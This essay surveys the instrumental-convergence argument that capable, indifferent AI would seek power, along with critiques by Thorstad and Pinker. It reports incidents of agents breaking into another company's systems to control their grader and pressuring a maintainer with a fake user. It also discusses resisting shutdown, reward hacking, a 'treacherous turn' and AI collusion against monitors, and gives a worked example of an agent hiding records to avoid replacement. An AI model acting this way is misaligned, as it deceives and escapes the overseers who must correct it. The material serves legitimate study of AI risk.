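# Could a capable AI that is indifferent to people come to dominate society? The argument from instrumental convergence and its critics

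## The worry about an AI that bargains without empathy

Some people fear an AI system that makes deals better than any person can, feels nothing for the people it deals with, and wants above all to win. They worry that it would gain money, allies and secrets with each deal until nobody was in a position to refuse it. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have debated a more careful version of this worry, which they call instrumental convergence. According to this argument, a capable system might push people aside simply because power helps with almost any goal, whether or not the system is unfeeling or wants to win.

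The popular version of this worry spread widely in 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *AI companies are creating 'all-powerful psychopaths.' Maybe not a great idea?* (2026) listed the marks of a psychopath (lying, law-breaking, recklessness, no remorse) and attributed them to the most powerful models. The phrase in the headline comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who was paraphrasing what he thinks the companies are admitting. By November the specialists sounded more alarmed than the newspapers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months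 a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. Mother Jones said that so short a timeline was an outlier even among worried specialists, and that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

### Capability, drive and concern

The worry combines capability, a drive towards a goal, and a lack of concern for people, each of which can exist without the other two. Capability is skill at getting results. A newly retired surgeon may have plenty of it while wishing everybody well and pursuing no goal. A kind person with little skill can still be driven, like a club chess player who studies every evening but keeps losing. A lawnmower has no concern for people and will cut a toe just as it cuts grass, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

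Drive makes a system an agent. An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions based on what it expects them to bring about. A woman who goes out for milk, finds the shop shut and walks on to the petrol station is behaving as an agent. Her final goal, the thing she pursues for its own sake, is probably a cup of tea. Milk is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps her achieve another goal.

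Many useful machines lack the generality or the agency that the worry requires. A narrow system is competent in only one bounded domain. For example, the chess program on a phone can beat any human champion but cannot book a taxi. A non-agentic system, which some writers call tool AI, answers questions or makes predictions, as a weather forecasting program does, but does not act to bring about outcomes. A system can be narrow without being non-agentic, and vice versa. The chess program picks its moves in order to win, so it is an agent of a sort within the game. A chatbot that only answers questions may cover every subject but take no action on any of them.

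The frightening case needs all the ingredients in one system, so a sceptic can challenge whichever looks weakest. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, disputes the drive, arguing that we imagine machines rising against us because we attribute to them human emotions and urges that they do not have. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive and commandeering resources reveal more about us than about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue it. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* questions the capability, arguing that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, so in most scenarios people could stop a hostile machine by cutting one of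 them off. It adds that a truly intelligent system might see that destroying what it needs to run would defeat its purpose.

The reply to Cashmore is that an AI doesn't need emotions to be dangerous. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark says the danger requires only "competence aimed at a goal", not consciousness or a desire to dominate. If that is right, the danger remains even if Cashmore is correct that AI lacks emotions. His point removes the danger only if the harmful kind of goal-pursuit depends on something like human urges, which evolution gave us and nobody has given machines.

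### Malice, indifference and empathy

The missing concern causes the most confusion, because people tend to hear it as hostility. Indifference means giving people's welfare and authority no weight of their own, without any ill will. A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Suppose an agent ranks the possible outcomes of a deal by the score

$$S = x + w\,y$$

where *x* is what the agent gains, *y* is what the other party gains, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to the other party's fortunes. Malice is a *w* below zero: the agent will give up something of its own to leave the other party worse off. Indifference is a *w* of exactly zero. An indifferent agent will not spend a penny to hurt you, and it will not spend a penny to spare you either.

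Suppose a deal would leave the agent 1 better off and the other party 1,000 worse off. At *w* = 0 the score is 1, so the agent accepts. At *w* = 0.01 the score is 1 − 10 = −9, so it declines. A very small amount of concern is therefore enough to rule out great harm for a trivial gain, but not for a larger one. If the agent gained 11 instead, the score would be 1 and it would accept.

An indifferent agent therefore does not cause harm for its own sake, and a fine or a broken contract can deter it if the penalty reaches *x*. But no amount of damage to others would in itself make it hesitate. Russell gives the example of a passenger who tells an AI driver to reach the airport as fast as possible but forgets to mention traffic laws. The passenger makes the flight, but the car runs over a group of schoolchildren on the way because its objective gave their safety no weight. Russell interprets the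 Hugging Face break-in the same way. He told the Los Angeles Times that the models wanted to pass their test and "didn't care what damage was caused". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told the same paper that harm without malicious intent is arguably the most important problem of all.

The definition includes authority as well as welfare because an agent can also be indifferent to people's orders. When a person tells such an agent to stop, the fact that it is an order carries no weight. The agent treats it as one more fact about what is likely to happen next, and obeys it or works around it depending on which scores higher.

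The word "empathy" is similarly ambiguous. People use it for feeling what another person feels, predicting what another person will feel, and giving that person's interests some weight. These often occur separately. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still turn him every two hours, because he matters and it is her job. A doting grandfather may feel a great deal for his grandchild and still fail to predict which present the child will like. A confidence trickster predicts his victims' feelings very well, because his living depends on it, but gives their interests no weight.

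The Los Angeles Times column describes psychopaths as people who cannot see that their actions cause harm "or just don't care". These are very different faults. Better information may fix a system that fails to foresee that people will suffer, but if the system foresees the suffering and gives it no weight, better information only makes it more effective.

Empathy can mean predicting someone's feelings or caring about them, and bargaining shows how different these can be. Suppose a man asks £240,000 for his house but would take £200,000 because he dreads another winter of strangers walking through it. A buyer who notices the dread offers £201,000, and reading the seller's feelings so accurately could save him up to £39,000. The AI people fear, which bargains without caring about the other side, would need to be very good at this kind of prediction.

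So an AI's lack of feeling matters less to the popular worry than it seems to. Clark contrasts the calculators with Kant's rule that one should treat people as ends and never merely as means, but a person can follow that rule out of duty, without any warm feeling. In principle, a machine could too. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained in a DT Next article that "we haven't yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity". The complaint makes most sense if "care" means giving weight to people's interests. Whether a machine could also feel concern for people is a separate question, and people could be quite safe with a system that felt nothing but gave their interests due weight.

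### Power and the ways to get it

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Ten thousand pounds in savings, for example, helps whether its owner wants to travel, retrain or leave a bad marriage. Having power over some things is far from domination, where people can no longer correct, stop or outvote an AI system on matters important to them.

A village sports club can illustrate domination on a small scale. Suppose the treasurer alone has the bank login, keeps the membership list and understands the rules for calling a vote. The members may like him, and he may run the club well, but if they came to dislike what he does, they would have no way to change it. He might have gained this position by a takeover, which is domination gained by a deliberate bid against human resistance. In that case, the members tried to replace him and he changed the passwords. He might also have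 gained it without any such bid, because nobody else wanted to do the accounts and after fifteen years nobody else knew how.

An agent can gain power in four ways, and people use all of them on one another.

- It can gain power by exchange. A grocer sells vegetables for twenty years, saves the profits and buys the shop next door.
- It can gain power by persuasion, changing what others believe or want so that they act on its behalf. A parent talks the other parents into electing her to the school board.
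- It can take power, by force, theft or stealth. A burglar does this on a small scale, and so did the models that broke into Hugging Face.
- It can receive authority that others hand to it. A father who is tired of paperwork signs a power of attorney, and his daughter now runs his bank account.

Of the ways an AI could gain power, only taking has to go against the will of the person who loses by it. An honest exchange leaves both sides better off in their own judgment, so it is hard to identify the deal that made a trader too powerful. The role of empathy also varies by route. Skill at predicting feelings helps with exchange and persuasion, while indifference to people removes an internal restraint on theft and lying. Delegation depends least on the system's character, because people hand authority to whatever is quick, cheap and reliable, even if the system didn't seek it.

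People were actively debating that route by December 2026. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that many people had recently said they oppose handing the future over to AI, a position he shares. He also reported that many had realised how strong the pressure for a handover would be once somebody builds a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

### The dispute in late 2026

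Companies now sell AI agents, which are language models that are given a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and that plan and act over many steps. The usual measure of their ability is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Length here means the hours a human expert would need, and the agent itself may take much less time or more. METR updated its measurements in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that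 take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from inside AI companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam requires success four times in five and finds time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen at OpenAI. He attributes the gap between these figures and the longer horizons reported elsewhere to the messiness of real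 work. People nonetheless already use these agents in their jobs, so the question of what such systems would do with more skill and more freedom applies to existing products as well as to hypothetical machines.

People who accept the convergence argument hold that a capable and indifferent agent would have reason to seek control over people, almost whatever its final goal. Some critics agree that power would be useful to such an agent but deny that it would therefore try to dominate. Others think narrow, non-agentic systems could provide most of AI's benefits at much less risk. Others expect trade, law and rivals to restrain a stronger system, as they restrain powerful people and firms. Some also think the focus on AI seizing control overlooks a likelier outcome, in which people gradually give control away.

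## The argument that an indifferent, capable system would seek control

The argument began with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only job is to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for people's safety. No programmer would have asked for this behavior. The robot would work out that these actions help it win, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more with more computing power.

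Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless somebody specifically counteracts them. The word doesn't imply feeling. A commuter who carries an umbrella every wet morning has a drive in this sense, even if he has no feelings about umbrellas.

Omohundro's reasoning came from economics. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps, it has the drink it started with and has lost three pence. Omohundro thought that an agent able to improve itself would find and correct such inconsistencies until it had a single consistent scale of preferences, which economists call a utility function. It would then choose the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the possible outcomes' values to the agent, each weighted by its probability). The Machine Intelligence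 Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has long worked from the same premise. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the claim that coherent decisions imply a utility function.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the case for worry into two independent claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and this skill doesn't determine which goals to have. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the program will play to lose as skillfully as it once played to win.

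The thesis challenges a common hope that a sufficiently clever machine would see that hurting people is wrong and therefore stop. Bostrom could grant that the machine would see this, but it would stop only if it also cared. The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it leaves open which goals engineers will actually produce in AI systems, and much of the later dispute is about that.

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many different agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

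### Why such different agents would want the same things

Stuart Russell gave a short argument that a capable system would try to survive. A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody told it to protect itself. Its survival matters only as a means of getting the coffee fetched, so it would have no reason to object to being switched off if it expected an identical robot to bring the coffee just as fast.

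Russell moved the problem from exotic machines to an ordinary errand, and he blamed it on the standard way of building AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine maximises it. He and his colleagues then looked for a way out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot has a plan but is unsure what the plan is worth to its owner. It thinks +10 and −8 equally likely. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, she will allow the plan when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −8, so the expected value is 5. With *u* for the plan's unknown worth to her,

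$$E[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[u],\,0)$$

and a robot that wants what its owner wants does at least as well by leaving the switch alone. The result assumes that the owner knows her own mind. It also depends on the robot's doubt. A robot certain that the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and if the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it loses. For Russell, then, the incentive to resist shutdown comes from a machine's certainty about its objective, and designers could avoid it by building machines that stay unsure.

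An agent has reason to keep its goals unchanged because it judges the future by the goals it has now. A father offered a pill that would make him stop loving his children, and feel content about it, would refuse because he cares now about what would happen to them. An agent would have the same reason to object when its makers propose to correct its goals. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may gain by really changing them, such as by becoming an agent that keeps its promises, because people will then trade with it.

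Resources are the easiest to explain, since money, computing power and raw materials can serve almost any purpose. It is harder to see why an agent with a modest goal would want more than a modest amount. In his MIRI talk, Yudkowsky answers this with the example of a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Once the cauldron looks full, the robot might be 99.9% sure of success, but adding another bucket, or guarding against anyone who might tip the cauldron over, could raise that to 99.99%. The gain is tiny, but neither extra effort nor a flooded workshop lowers the score, so the robot keeps going. A modest goal limits how much an agent seeks only if something in its objective penalizes further effort.

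Self-improvement helps an agent because a better planner gets more of whatever it plans for. But it can conflict with another convergent goal, preserving the agent's current goals. An agent that rewrites itself or builds a successor risks producing something with different goals, the same problem its own makers faced. The MIRI talk lists keeping goals stable under self-modification among the open technical problems. An agent that had not solved this problem might have good reason not to modify itself.

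None of these goals is about people, but people own most of the resources and can switch the agent off or change its goals. An indifferent agent would treat the possibility of such interference as one more risk to its plans. Controlling people would remove that risk and give the agent their resources.

### A purchasing agent with one instruction

Suppose a garden furniture firm puts an AI agent in charge of buying timber and tells it only to maximise the firm's margin, meaning its earnings minus its spending. The agent saves the firm £5 million a year. The best available replacement would save £4 million, and the agent estimates a 20% chance that the finance director will switch to it this year. The expected loss to the margin is 0.2 × £1 million, or £200,000. Keeping the supplier records in a form that only the agent can follow would cost £30,000 in wasted effort but rule out a replacement.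 This would raise the expected margin, the agent's only standard, by £170,000.

Cash helps because sawmills give a discount to customers who pay in advance. With £2 million in hand, the agent would save £100,000 from a 5% discount. Information can be worth more. If the agent learns that a mill asking £220 a cubic metre would accept £180 because it must sell by Friday to pay its staff, it can save £400,000 on 10,000 cubic metres. The agent also benefits from weakening its rivals. Another furniture maker's bids are raising the price of the same timber by £15 a cubic metre, so an exclusive contract that cuts off the competitor's supply would save £150,000 a year. More computing power would make all these calculations more accurate.

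Now suppose the managers consider requiring the agent to treat small suppliers fairly, which would reduce the margin by £300,000. Under the agent's present instruction, this rule is only a loss, so the agent has a reason to argue against it. If a slanted forecast would persuade the managers more easily than an honest one, the agent also has a reason to slant the forecast.

Human buyers do many of these things, and their employers consider them good at their jobs. But a human buyer also likes the man at the sawmill, wants to be home by six and wants to avoid prison, whereas the agent's only goal is the margin.

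A firm with a ruthless buyer is still nowhere near dominating society. Proponents of the argument think the same reasons would lead a far more capable agent to dominate it, because each reason still applies at every larger scale. The philosopher David Thorstad and the psychologist Steven Pinker both deny that this follows.

### Goals that nobody chose

The purchasing agent is dangerous because its managers wrote a careless instruction. The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom offered as an illustration and not a forecast, uses up the Earth to make paperclips for the same reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that writing better instructions is not enough, because nobody writes a modern AI's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and whatever goals it then has are a by-product.

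Their main analogy is evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes. People came to want sweetness, sex and company, which used to help them have descendants. Once they had the means, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might produce a system that pursues something that only accompanied helpfulness during training. The difference might not show until the system had options it never had in training.

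They also argue that training on hard problems favours persistence, because a system that keeps going when its first approach fails will solve more of them than one that gives up. A persistent enough system behaves as if it wants to succeed.

The rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument follows the older one. A superintelligence with some odd goal would seek resources and freedom from interference, and they think very few of its possible goals would be best met by a world that included healthy and free people. Yudkowsky had written years earlier that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". They also believe humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a system able to defeat everyone would leave no chance to try again. They conclude that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone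 will die, and they call for an international ban on trying.

The book thus adds a claim about likelihood to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued that a brilliant machine could have almost any goal, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will in practice produce a bad one. Their claim is much stronger, and analogies with evolution cannot establish it by themselves, since evolution had no engineers correcting the results along the way.

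### Honesty while weak

Someone who has used an AI agent for a year without trouble may wonder what the fuss is about. Holders of the argument think a year of good service is poor evidence, and the purchasing agent shows why. Suppose it could cheat a sawmill out of £200,000 with a false complaint about quality, and that the firm would lose £2 million in damages and lost business if the mill found out. If *q* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain in pounds is

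$$200{,}000 - 2{,}000{,}000\,q$$

which is positive only when *q* is below 10%. A clumsy agent that the mill would catch half the time expects to lose £800,000, so it deals honestly. A much more skilful agent, which the mill would catch one time in fifty, expects to gain £160,000. Its goal is the same as before and it has always given the mill a weight of zero. Only the odds have changed.

An observer can therefore learn very little from the honest period. If she starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to care about suppliers or be indifferent to them, seeing honest dealing should raise her probability that it cares from 50% to only about 50.5%. This is because a caring agent would certainly deal honestly at this stage, and an indifferent one would do so 98% of the time. Bostrom later called the moment when such an agent changes its behaviour the "treacherous turn".

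Setting AI systems to watch one another may not help either. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that many safety schemes rely on one AI policing others. If every AI would join a takeover given the chance, he argued, they could wait and act together, and none would be left to stop them. There would probably be some warning signs, according to Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, but they could be ambiguous, and companies rushing to release powerful systems would have a strong incentive to continue.

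A critic can fairly complain that this makes the argument hard to refute, since good behaviour is now almost no evidence against it. But by the same arithmetic, bad behaviour by a weak system is very informative. A caring agent would never have cheated the mill, so a single clumsy fraud would nearly prove that the agent was indifferent. Tests in which an agent wrongly believes that nobody is watching can also distinguish caring agents from indifferent ones, at least until agents become good at recognising tests. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as a central difficulty that developers can safely test a system only where it has no real chance to take control, and must then hope that the behaviour they saw carries over to situations where it does.

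### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had earlier split the argument into premises that people can dispute one at a time. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. His *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk* describes an existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the whole future and everything the human species might do with it. The 2021 report gives each premise a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the premises before it are true.

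| Premise | What it claims | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
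| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen to above 10%.

The claims about possibility and incentives concern technology and money, not convergence, and events since 2021 have mostly made them easier to believe. Convergence matters most for the claims about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Without it, a system with slightly wrong goals would do slightly wrong things, such as ordering too much oak, and somebody would notice and correct it. If convergence holds, many quite different mistakes about goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour. The claim about disempowerment also relies on convergence, which would give systems from different companies,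 with different faults, reasons to resist human correction.

The orthogonality thesis supports the list in two places. It counters the idea that alignment will happen without effort because more intelligent systems will be kinder. It also supports the last premise, because if great intelligence did bring good values, a world run by AI systems might turn out well, and humanity's loss of power would be less clearly a catastrophe.

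The total is very sensitive to the premises that depend on convergence. A reader who accepts everything else gets a total of about 0.5% if they put alignment difficulty at 4%, and about 10% if they put it at 80%. The reviewers whom Carlsmith invited to comment differed far more widely, from Thorstad, at well under 1%, to Soares, at above 75%. The format also biases the total downwards. Six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%, so somebody who hedges a little at every step will end up doubting the conclusion even if each step seems nearly certain. The list is most useful for finding where two people disagree, and Carlsmith has since turned to remedies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the version of the alignment problem that he considers highest-stakes and then how he thinks people might solve it technically.

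### Christiano's first Hinton Lecture

Paul Christiano, of OpenAI's board, gave the most prominent recent statement of the argument on 9 November 2026 in Toronto, when he opened that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the lecture as "AI alignment: What's working and what's not", while the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin is titled "Why AI might try to take over". Christiano admitted that an AI trying to take over would be "a very peculiar thing to happen", since it is not obvious how people who write some code and run it would end up in a conflict with it.

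His answer starts with how companies train AI. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton called the method a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and not for really helping anyone. A system that comes to want high scores will cheat when cheating is the easiest way to get them. When its trainers penalise the cheating they find, some systems stop, but others learn to cheat in ways that are harder to find.

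El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that, in the lecture, Christiano next suggested such systems might come to regard people as the largest obstacle to their score and look for ways to reduce human interference. They would prefer people to be distracted, or someone to have already tampered with whatever people rely on to check the systems. Christiano suggested that their control could then snowball as they take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies.

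This version of the argument requires only a system that pursues high scores, not one with an exotic goal. Similarly, the purchasing agent might find that editing the accounts raises the margin faster than negotiating over timber, and that the auditors are then an obstacle. When he joined the OpenAI board in September, Christiano (2026) had warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he added that reinforcement learning might lead agents to seek power and resources and hide their tracks, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility.

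Christiano relied most on the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the system that was grading them. In their introduction to the lectures, he and Wiblin say the incident went almost the same way as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Christiano gave a small example of an agent that did treat humans as an obstacle. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, posted malicious code during a safety test, "ran into humans as an obstacle", and invented a fake user to put pressure on the person who maintained the software. Neither case shows an ambition to take over fully, which is the element that matters most to the argument.

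The newsletter writer thezvi agrees with Christiano's reasoning and connects it to classical instrumental convergence. If a task is hard enough, the best way to score well is to take over the grading, and the agent may then need to take over more to protect what it has done. But he also lists ways this escalation could stop. The AI might get its reward and not care about controlling anything further, it might decide that the risks weren't worth it, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many readers accept that an AI would cheat on a test, and even break into a computer to do it, but disagree with Christiano that the problem would grow until people couldn't recover from it.

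Christiano's most quoted estimate, that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", is conditional on people building AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the true figure is much lower because he doesn't expect the world to take the fastest path, but he thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He also said that there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases to work from, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. El Diario de Sonora omits the condition and presents the coin flip as his estimate for the next few years.

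His figures for shorter periods are lower but have been rising. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A week after the lecture, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of a takeover in the coming year, and he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had changed his mind largely because of the speed of AI progress. He pointed to the performance of AI systems in mathematics and computer science research, and to reports from Anthropic and METR that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. This supports Carlsmith's first premise, that people will soon be able to build such systems, but doesn't show what goals those systems would have.

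## The objection that useful power does not imply a bid for domination

Many critics of the convergence argument agree that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help an AI agent achieve almost any goal. But they deny that the agent would therefore try to take control of society.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most careful version of this objection. He finds two separate claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis, and adds a third that the argument needs if it is to end in catastrophe. Applied to power, they are:

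- Goal Realization: power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its own.

Thorstad tests the steps between these claims on himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of him. Yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization, which is about what would help achieve a goal, therefore does not establish Goal Pursuit, which is about what agents will do. Agents usually have several goals that conflict with one another.

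Thorstad does pursue money in a mild way, since he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But even if Goal Pursuit is true, it doesn't settle how far agents will go. Few people chase money at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is only partly because they expect to fail, and also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

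Bostrom wrote as if Goal Realization implied Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad complains that later writers often define convergence as Goal Realization and then assume the rest without argument. The earlier example of the timber-buying agent shows how easily this happens. The agent cared only about the firm's margin, so it would take any step that was useful to it. An agent that cared about several things might find a step useful and still not take it.

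The best reply to Thorstad is that he leaves the bank alone because he cares about people, and an indifferent agent doesn't. An agent forgoes a great gain only if taking it would conflict with something it values. If Thorstad still had uses for the money and a guaranteed getaway, but no longer cared about others, fairness or the law, it is hard to see what would stop him from robbing the bank. Similarly, an indifferent agent that would gain from taking power and could expect to get away with it would take it, unless doing so conflicted with something else it valued.

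What restrains an agent need not be kindness. A man who wants a quiet life won't rob a bank, even if he doesn't care about its customers. An AI agent might similarly dislike effort or large side effects, or follow a rule against theft for its own sake. But the agent's values do have to include some such restraint. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling robot kept going because its values included none.

So Thorstad and his opponents mostly disagree about what AI agents will value. Instrumental convergence can't settle that disagreement, because it only describes what agents do once they have their values. This supports Thorstad's view that the argument needs substantial assumptions about an agent's motives, though writers have often presented it as needing hardly any.

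His third claim may also ask for more than the argument requires. Carlsmith's premise was that *some* systems would seek power, and a few might be enough. Suppose only one agent in a thousand would go as far as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes, and that companies build a thousand agents whose values vary independently. The chance that at least one would go that far is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

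or 63%. The independence matters a great deal here. A thousand copies of the same model probably share most of their values, so they are closer to one draw than to a thousand. And an agent that bids for control alone still has to succeed.

### How much misalignment would be enough

Defenders of the argument usually say that AI agents will lack Thorstad's scruples because they will be misaligned, meaning they will act on goals their makers didn't intend. Thorstad divides this reasoning into two claims, that developers will soon release many misaligned agents and that such agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

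He objects that the two steps need different amounts of misalignment. It would not be surprising if developers released a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly more than it should. Such a system would be misaligned, but it would not be very dangerous. For misalignment to lead to the loss of human control, the agent's values have to be much more seriously wrong.

Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to people losing their power. In rapid swamping, it gives that loss some weight, but wants something else so much that the gains it could realistically make outweigh the loss. If an agent scores an action as *S* = *x* + *wy*, where *x* is its own gain, *y* is the effect on others and *w* is the weight it gives them, then *w* is too small in the first case and *x* is very large in the second. Suppose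 people losing control has a *y* of −1,000,000, and a reasonably designed agent has a *w* of 0.1. It then counts the loss as 100,000. The green tea enthusiast might gain 50 from running the world's tea supply, so it would score −99,950 by taking over and has no reason to try.

If *w* falls to 0.00001, the agent underweights the loss to people. It counts the same loss as only 10, so a gain of 11 is enough to make a takeover worthwhile. A takeover can also be worthwhile with *w* still at 0.1 if the agent wants paperclips without limit. If a takeover would bring it a gain of 200,000, that outweighs the loss to people, which still counts as 100,000.

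Thorstad then asks why we should expect errors of this size. One common answer is that designers reward the wrong thing. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Real cases are less extreme. One agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any dry ones.

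Another answer is that an agent may learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in other settings. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that this happens and that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them. But he says that no known case comes close to the scale of error the argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems.

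He also thinks that language models are harder to mislead with a careless instruction, because they understand so much of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

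This is good evidence against the fear that a machine will wreck the world by taking an order too literally, but weak evidence about what the model cares about. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that understands exactly why an act is wrong and isn't moved by it, and such a machine would give the same answer if it wanted to please the person asking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from what training produces, and their argument doesn't depend on machines taking orders too literally.

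The small scale of known errors may also reflect the limited abilities of the agents that made them. The key-collecting agent did little harm, but it could collect only keys. As an agent gets better at acting on its goals, the same error in those goals can do more damage. Thorstad, however, expects more capable systems to learn from a wider range of situations and so to make fewer such errors. Finding out which effect is stronger requires evidence about trained systems.

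Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, including the mathematical ones, don't establish it, and that governments' great concern about extinction from AI needs an equally strong argument. Someone could agree that the claim is unproven and still want precautions, just as a surveyor may close a bridge without proof that a crack will spread. But the surveyor has seen other cracks spread, so she knows the chance isn't negligible. Nobody has seen an AI system take over a society, so advocates of precaution must estimate the probability from arguments instead, and Thorstad finds those arguments weak.

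### Where the wish to dominate comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a simpler explanation for why people find the argument persuasive. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he said that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because we evolved through natural selection, a competition in which our ancestors did better if they could push rivals aside.

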